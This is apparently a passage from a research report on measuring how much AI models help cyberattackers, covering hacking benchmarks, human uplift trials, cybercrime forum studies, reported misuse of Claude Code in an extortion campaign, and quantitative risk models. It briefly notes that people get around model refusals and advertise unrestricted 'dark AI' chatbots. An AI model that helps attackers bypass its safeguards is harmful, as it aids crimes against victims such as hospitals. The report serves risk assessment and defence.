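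Some tests remain difficult. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rates are:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty labels are an imperfect guide to what is hard for AI. Researchers choosing tasks for a new human trial would do better to run current agents on them first.

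The results of a human trial also depend on what agents can do alone. If an agent nearly always completes a task by itself, anyone who can operate it will succeed nearly every time. Their uplift then depends mainly on how well they would do without AI, and is largest for people who would otherwise fail.

Findings about models that people can download and run themselves also go out of date. The Decoder reports that open models were 5.7 months behind the best closed ones in Lyptus's tests. In 2025, AISI estimated a lag of 6 to 10 months. It has since found a smaller one, but warns that open models may not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly. If the lag stays at about six months, restricting access to a new model would delay wider access to similar abilities by only about that long.

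### Ways to keep a trial useful

#### Keeping the tasks

RAND could run its retest quickly because it still had the challenges. Keeping them private also makes them less likely to appear in a model's training data. Some models may have been trained on the two reverse-engineering programs. Other researchers cannot check private tasks, but giving outside teams access under an agreement not to publish the solutions could reduce this problem.

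Running an agent on the old tasks is cheap, but it can't replace testing new participants. A full repeat of the trial would need a new control group, and people may be increasingly reluctant to join one. METR had this problem when it tried to update its study of software developers. Its first study, with data from early 2025, had found that AI made experienced developers slower. METR thinks its second study probably underestimated the benefit of AI because developers were reluctant to work without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task.

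#### Comparing new models with old ones

METR's later *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned every participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, which did not involve hacking, and METR presents the work as a preliminary research note.

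This method could extend the result of an old hacking trial to a newer model. If people were 1.5 times as successful with an old model as without AI, and twice as successful with a new model as with the old one, people using the new model would be about three times as successful as people without AI. The uncertainty grows with each step. If each ratio's 95% interval runs from two-thirds to 1.5 times the estimate, the combined ratio's interval runs from about 1.7 to 5.3. The calculation also assumes that both trials use the same tasks and similar participants. It would not work on RAND's harder chains, where almost nobody succeeded with the old models.

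#### Reusing transcripts

The reanalysis of the 2025 biology trial shows how much researchers can learn from old conversations and notes. In one task, participants had to choose DNA fragments from a list and then join them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct fragments. Only 12 of them (21%) made the correct final product, so the laboratory work appeared to be the main obstacle.

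Rodriguez and colleagues, of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, checked the participants' notebooks. Many had requested several fragments, including the correct ones, but then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method. The success rate at the laboratory stage could therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%. The researchers also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the older models' mistakes.

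Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If better advice had led all of them to make the right choices and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, because people who chose badly may also have been less careful in the laboratory.

RAND could do something similar by putting its participants' questions to newer models and checking how often the answers improve. This would work best for the opening question in each conversation, because later questions depend on the old model's replies. Publishing the transcripts would let other researchers repeat the test with each new model, although RAND would first need to remove personal details and any attack code that could cause harm.

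#### Stating when a finding expires

Researchers could state what would make their conclusions obsolete, such as the passing of a fixed date. Engadget reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A date is easy to apply, but AI progress is too uneven for anyone to choose one reliably in advance.

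A condition based on test results would adapt to the pace of progress. RAND could have written that its finding about the harder chains applied to chatbots using models released by August 2025, and would need review once an agent completed one of those chains when prompted by someone without hacking knowledge. RAND could have checked that condition just before publication for less than $20 in model fees. Other findings would need different conditions, because a better model can make a finding that people failed with AI out of date, but a finding that AI helped them is more likely to remain true unless developers tighten the safeguards.

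## Whether the results carry over to real attackers

Even a precise, up-to-date trial can give a poor estimate of how much AI helps criminals, because participants work for a few hours on a target that researchers have prepared, and nobody tries to stop them. Some of these conditions exaggerate the benefit of AI, and others understate it.

### Motivation and time

If AI helped RAND's novices partly by keeping them motivated, the trial overstates uplift for criminals, who already have money to motivate them. But criminals may also work harder at learning to use the AI, in which case a trial would understate their uplift. Meta's use of employees could also skew its results in either direction, because people with less technical knowledge have more to gain from AI but may be less able to act on its advice.

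Short trials tend to understate uplift on hard attacks. Suppose an attack takes a novice 40 hours without AI and 20 hours with it. An eight-hour trial would find no uplift because nobody would finish, but a criminal with 30 hours to spare would succeed only with AI. A criminal with 60 hours would succeed either way, but would finish 20 hours sooner with AI. On easier attacks, a short trial can overstate uplift, because the people without AI might have caught up given another day.

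### Targets and defenders

Participants know that their target has a flaw, but a real attacker often does not. Suppose AI raises the success rate against a vulnerable machine from 20% to 38%, the figures used earlier to illustrate the 18-point uplift that Aguirre and colleagues reported. If only one real target in twenty has such a flaw, the success rate per target rises from 1% to 1.9%. The gain is then 0.9 percentage points instead of the trial's 18, although people with AI still succeed 1.9 times as often. The trial would understate the benefit if AI also helped attackers find vulnerable targets, because researchers give every participant a target at the start.

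The lack of defenders probably makes trials overstate uplift in percentage points too. If defenders stop half of attacks, the success rates fall from 20% to 10% without AI and from 38% to 19% with it, which halves the uplift but leaves the ratio unchanged. If people with AI are easier to detect, so that defenders stop two-thirds of their attacks and half of the others, the success rate with AI falls to about 13% and the uplift to less than 3 points. But AI might also help an attacker finish before anyone responds, and a trial without defenders would not measure that advantage.

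Sperisen and colleagues recommend testing AI against people who can detect and counter an attack. They warn that such tests are much more expensive and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. AI may also be helping defenders improve, so even an accurate measure of how much it helps attackers would not show whether more attacks will succeed.

### Tools, accomplices and refusals

Real attackers without AI often have more help than a trial's control group. They can buy stolen passwords, download attack scripts or pay someone else to do the difficult part. Suppose a novice succeeds 20% of the time with a search engine, 35% with a purchased script and 38% with AI. A trial comparing AI with the search engine would show an uplift of 18 points, but a criminal who already had the script would gain only 3.

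This overstatement is smaller where no script exists. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to need code written by a better programmer to exploit even a known flaw, but Claude Code can now write and run that code on demand.

Trials also leave out much of the work of committing a crime, such as tricking an employee by email, running servers and collecting the money. The measured uplift therefore excludes any help AI gives with these tasks.

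Models refused some requests in RAND's trial, so it may understate how much AI helps attackers who can get around refusals. Meta's test was unfiltered and may overstate the help for attackers who can't get around them.

### What criminals write about AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs of uplift in cybercrime forum discussions. They searched CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts, for AI-related words and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

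The researchers read 3,203 of these threads closely. About 600 came from random samples, some of them spread across topics. An AI model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it) or about hacking in the same way. About 80% of the threads it picked were relevant, but its finer categories were almost always wrong, so the researchers ignored them. The sample therefore leaned towards the discussions most likely to include beginners who had become capable hackers with AI.

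Hughes and colleagues found little sign of such people:

- **Beginners** got little out of AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts.
- **Skilled users** saved time on ordinary programming, much of it for legal jobs or hobbies. They often said that a person has to understand code to notice and fix the AI's mistakes.
- **"Dark AI" products**, which sellers advertise as chatbots without safeguards, attracted many requests for free access but no significant evidence of success. People claiming to have developed one of them admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot.
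- **New attack methods** were absent. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a vulnerability.

AI had made more difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, where people were already automating much of the work. Hacking trials test none of these activities.

The forum evidence seems to conflict with the trials, in which novices tended to gain more than experts. This may be partly because criminals have ready-made scripts and trial participants usually do not. "Novice" also covers people with very different levels of skill. The novices in the reverse-engineering experiment averaged two years' experience, so forum members might well have considered them skilled.

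#### What the forums may miss

Anyone can join these forums, so they reveal little about invitation-only groups or large criminal organisations. People who succeed with AI may also have good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a real breakthrough would normally lead members to sell tools, services or guides based on it. They found no serious trade of this kind in hacking.

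A lack of products for sale is only moderate evidence that nobody is succeeding with AI agents. It was stronger evidence for earlier hacking tools, because a criminal who wrote a good attack program could sell it. One who succeeds with Claude Code has less to sell, because customers can get Claude Code themselves. The researchers saw this happen with bots for browsing online marketplaces. When people asked for such a bot, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents, and no market developed.

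The 97,895 threads predate the newest agents, but Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. The extended data cover about five months in which forum members could use Opus 4.6, one of the two models that solved RAND's challenges. Using Claude to write code became common on the forums from January 2026, but mostly for general programming. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results, and people used agents mainly for routine administration and bots.

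The later evidence is more limited. The researchers read 575 threads, 548 of which an AI model had selected. They had found that AI selection alone gives a skewed picture. The data also do not cover models released after July.

The forum study and RAND's retest can both be right, because RAND tested what an agent could do, while Hughes and colleagues looked at whether criminals were using AI for such attacks. Many people who could now hack with an agent may not have tried, or may find fraud easier and more profitable.

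### Documented attacks

Reports from AI companies show that some attackers use these tools. According to CoinGeek, a technology news site, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that someone had used Claude Code in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a cyber-espionage group had also used its AI. According to Hughes and colleagues' summary of that report, the group used AI to run widely available hacking tools on a larger scale, not to invent new techniques. They also cite a rebuttal suggesting that the AI often failed.

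If Anthropic's account is accurate, the extortion case proves that an attacker can use an AI agent in a real campaign against many organisations. No trial could prove this, because researchers cannot let participants extort hospitals. But the case does not show how much the AI helped, for three reasons:

- **Nobody knows what the attacker would have done without AI.** A skilled criminal might have attacked the same 17 organisations more slowly, or attacked ten of them. A beginner might have attacked none.
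- **The failures are missing.** If 20 people tried something similar and one managed it, the success rate was 5%. If 20,000 tried, it was 0.005%.
- **Companies choose which cases to publish.** An unusually ambitious attack is more likely to get a report than a hundred feeble ones. Hughes and colleagues add that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend.

Anthropic could partly fix the second problem by publishing how many accounts it caught attempting break-ins and how far each one got. The data would still leave out people who used other companies' models, and would not include a comparable group of attackers without AI.

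### Uplift estimates in risk models

Governments and companies ultimately want to know how much additional damage AI will cause, so risk analysts have to combine uplift with other estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different attacks, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each one calculates the expected damage per year:

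expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step. Murray and colleagues used past attacks, threat reports and other published data to estimate these chances for a world without AI, and an expert reviewed each model.

The estimates of AI's effect came from judgement rather than trials. For the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, nine security experts looked at tasks from two hacking benchmarks. They estimated how each value in the model would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty, then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates in the roles of five different experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

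Trials could replace some of this judgement:

| Input | What a trial could contribute |
|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Very little, because it depends on who decides to commit crimes |
| Attempts per attacker | The time AI saves on each attempt, but not how criminals would use that time |
| Chance of success | A direct estimate for technical steps, if the participants resemble the attackers |
| Damage per success | Very little, because it depends on the victim and on what the attacker does next |

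Even a perfect trial would leave much of the expected damage uncertain. In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $100,000, so the expected damage is $5 million a year. If a trial shows that AI doubles the chance of success, the estimate rises to $10 million. If experts also believe that AI will increase both the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker by half, it rises to $22.5 million, and more than half of that depends on the experts' two guesses.

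Analysts also have to decide whether to apply the trial result to real attacks as added percentage points or as a multiplier. In the earlier illustration, AI raised success from 20% to 38%. If real attacks succeed 2% of the time without AI, adding 18 points would give 20%, while multiplying by 1.9 would give 3.8%. Multiplying is the better choice if real attacks fail more often than attacks in the trial for reasons that AI does not affect, such as most targets lacking the flaw.

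Murray and colleagues agree that such estimates would ideally come from controlled uplift studies. They relied on experts instead because trials are expensive, cannot include a government's best hackers, and cannot test future models.

Murray and colleagues' results show that Claude can be an unreliable substitute for human experts. For the ransomware model, Claude's estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Claude also sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI, which makes little sense. In the models, the AI of late 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

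The estimates are probably too high because the models leave out any improvement in defences and assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities. Murray and colleagues justify the second assumption by noting that people can still bypass the safeguards of leading models. But Hughes and colleagues found that this had become difficult for ordinary forum members. From late 2024, methods for bypassing safeguards were hard to find and usually worked for a few days or a week. Murray and colleagues suggest that later models could include the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. A trial could help estimate this probability by giving participants a model with its normal safeguards and recording how many got the help they needed.

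The models also work poorly for attacks that beginners do not currently attempt. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers targeting the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. Without AI, the numbers of attackers and attempts would both be zero, so no multiplier from a trial could produce an estimate. Analysts would have to guess how many people would try with AI.
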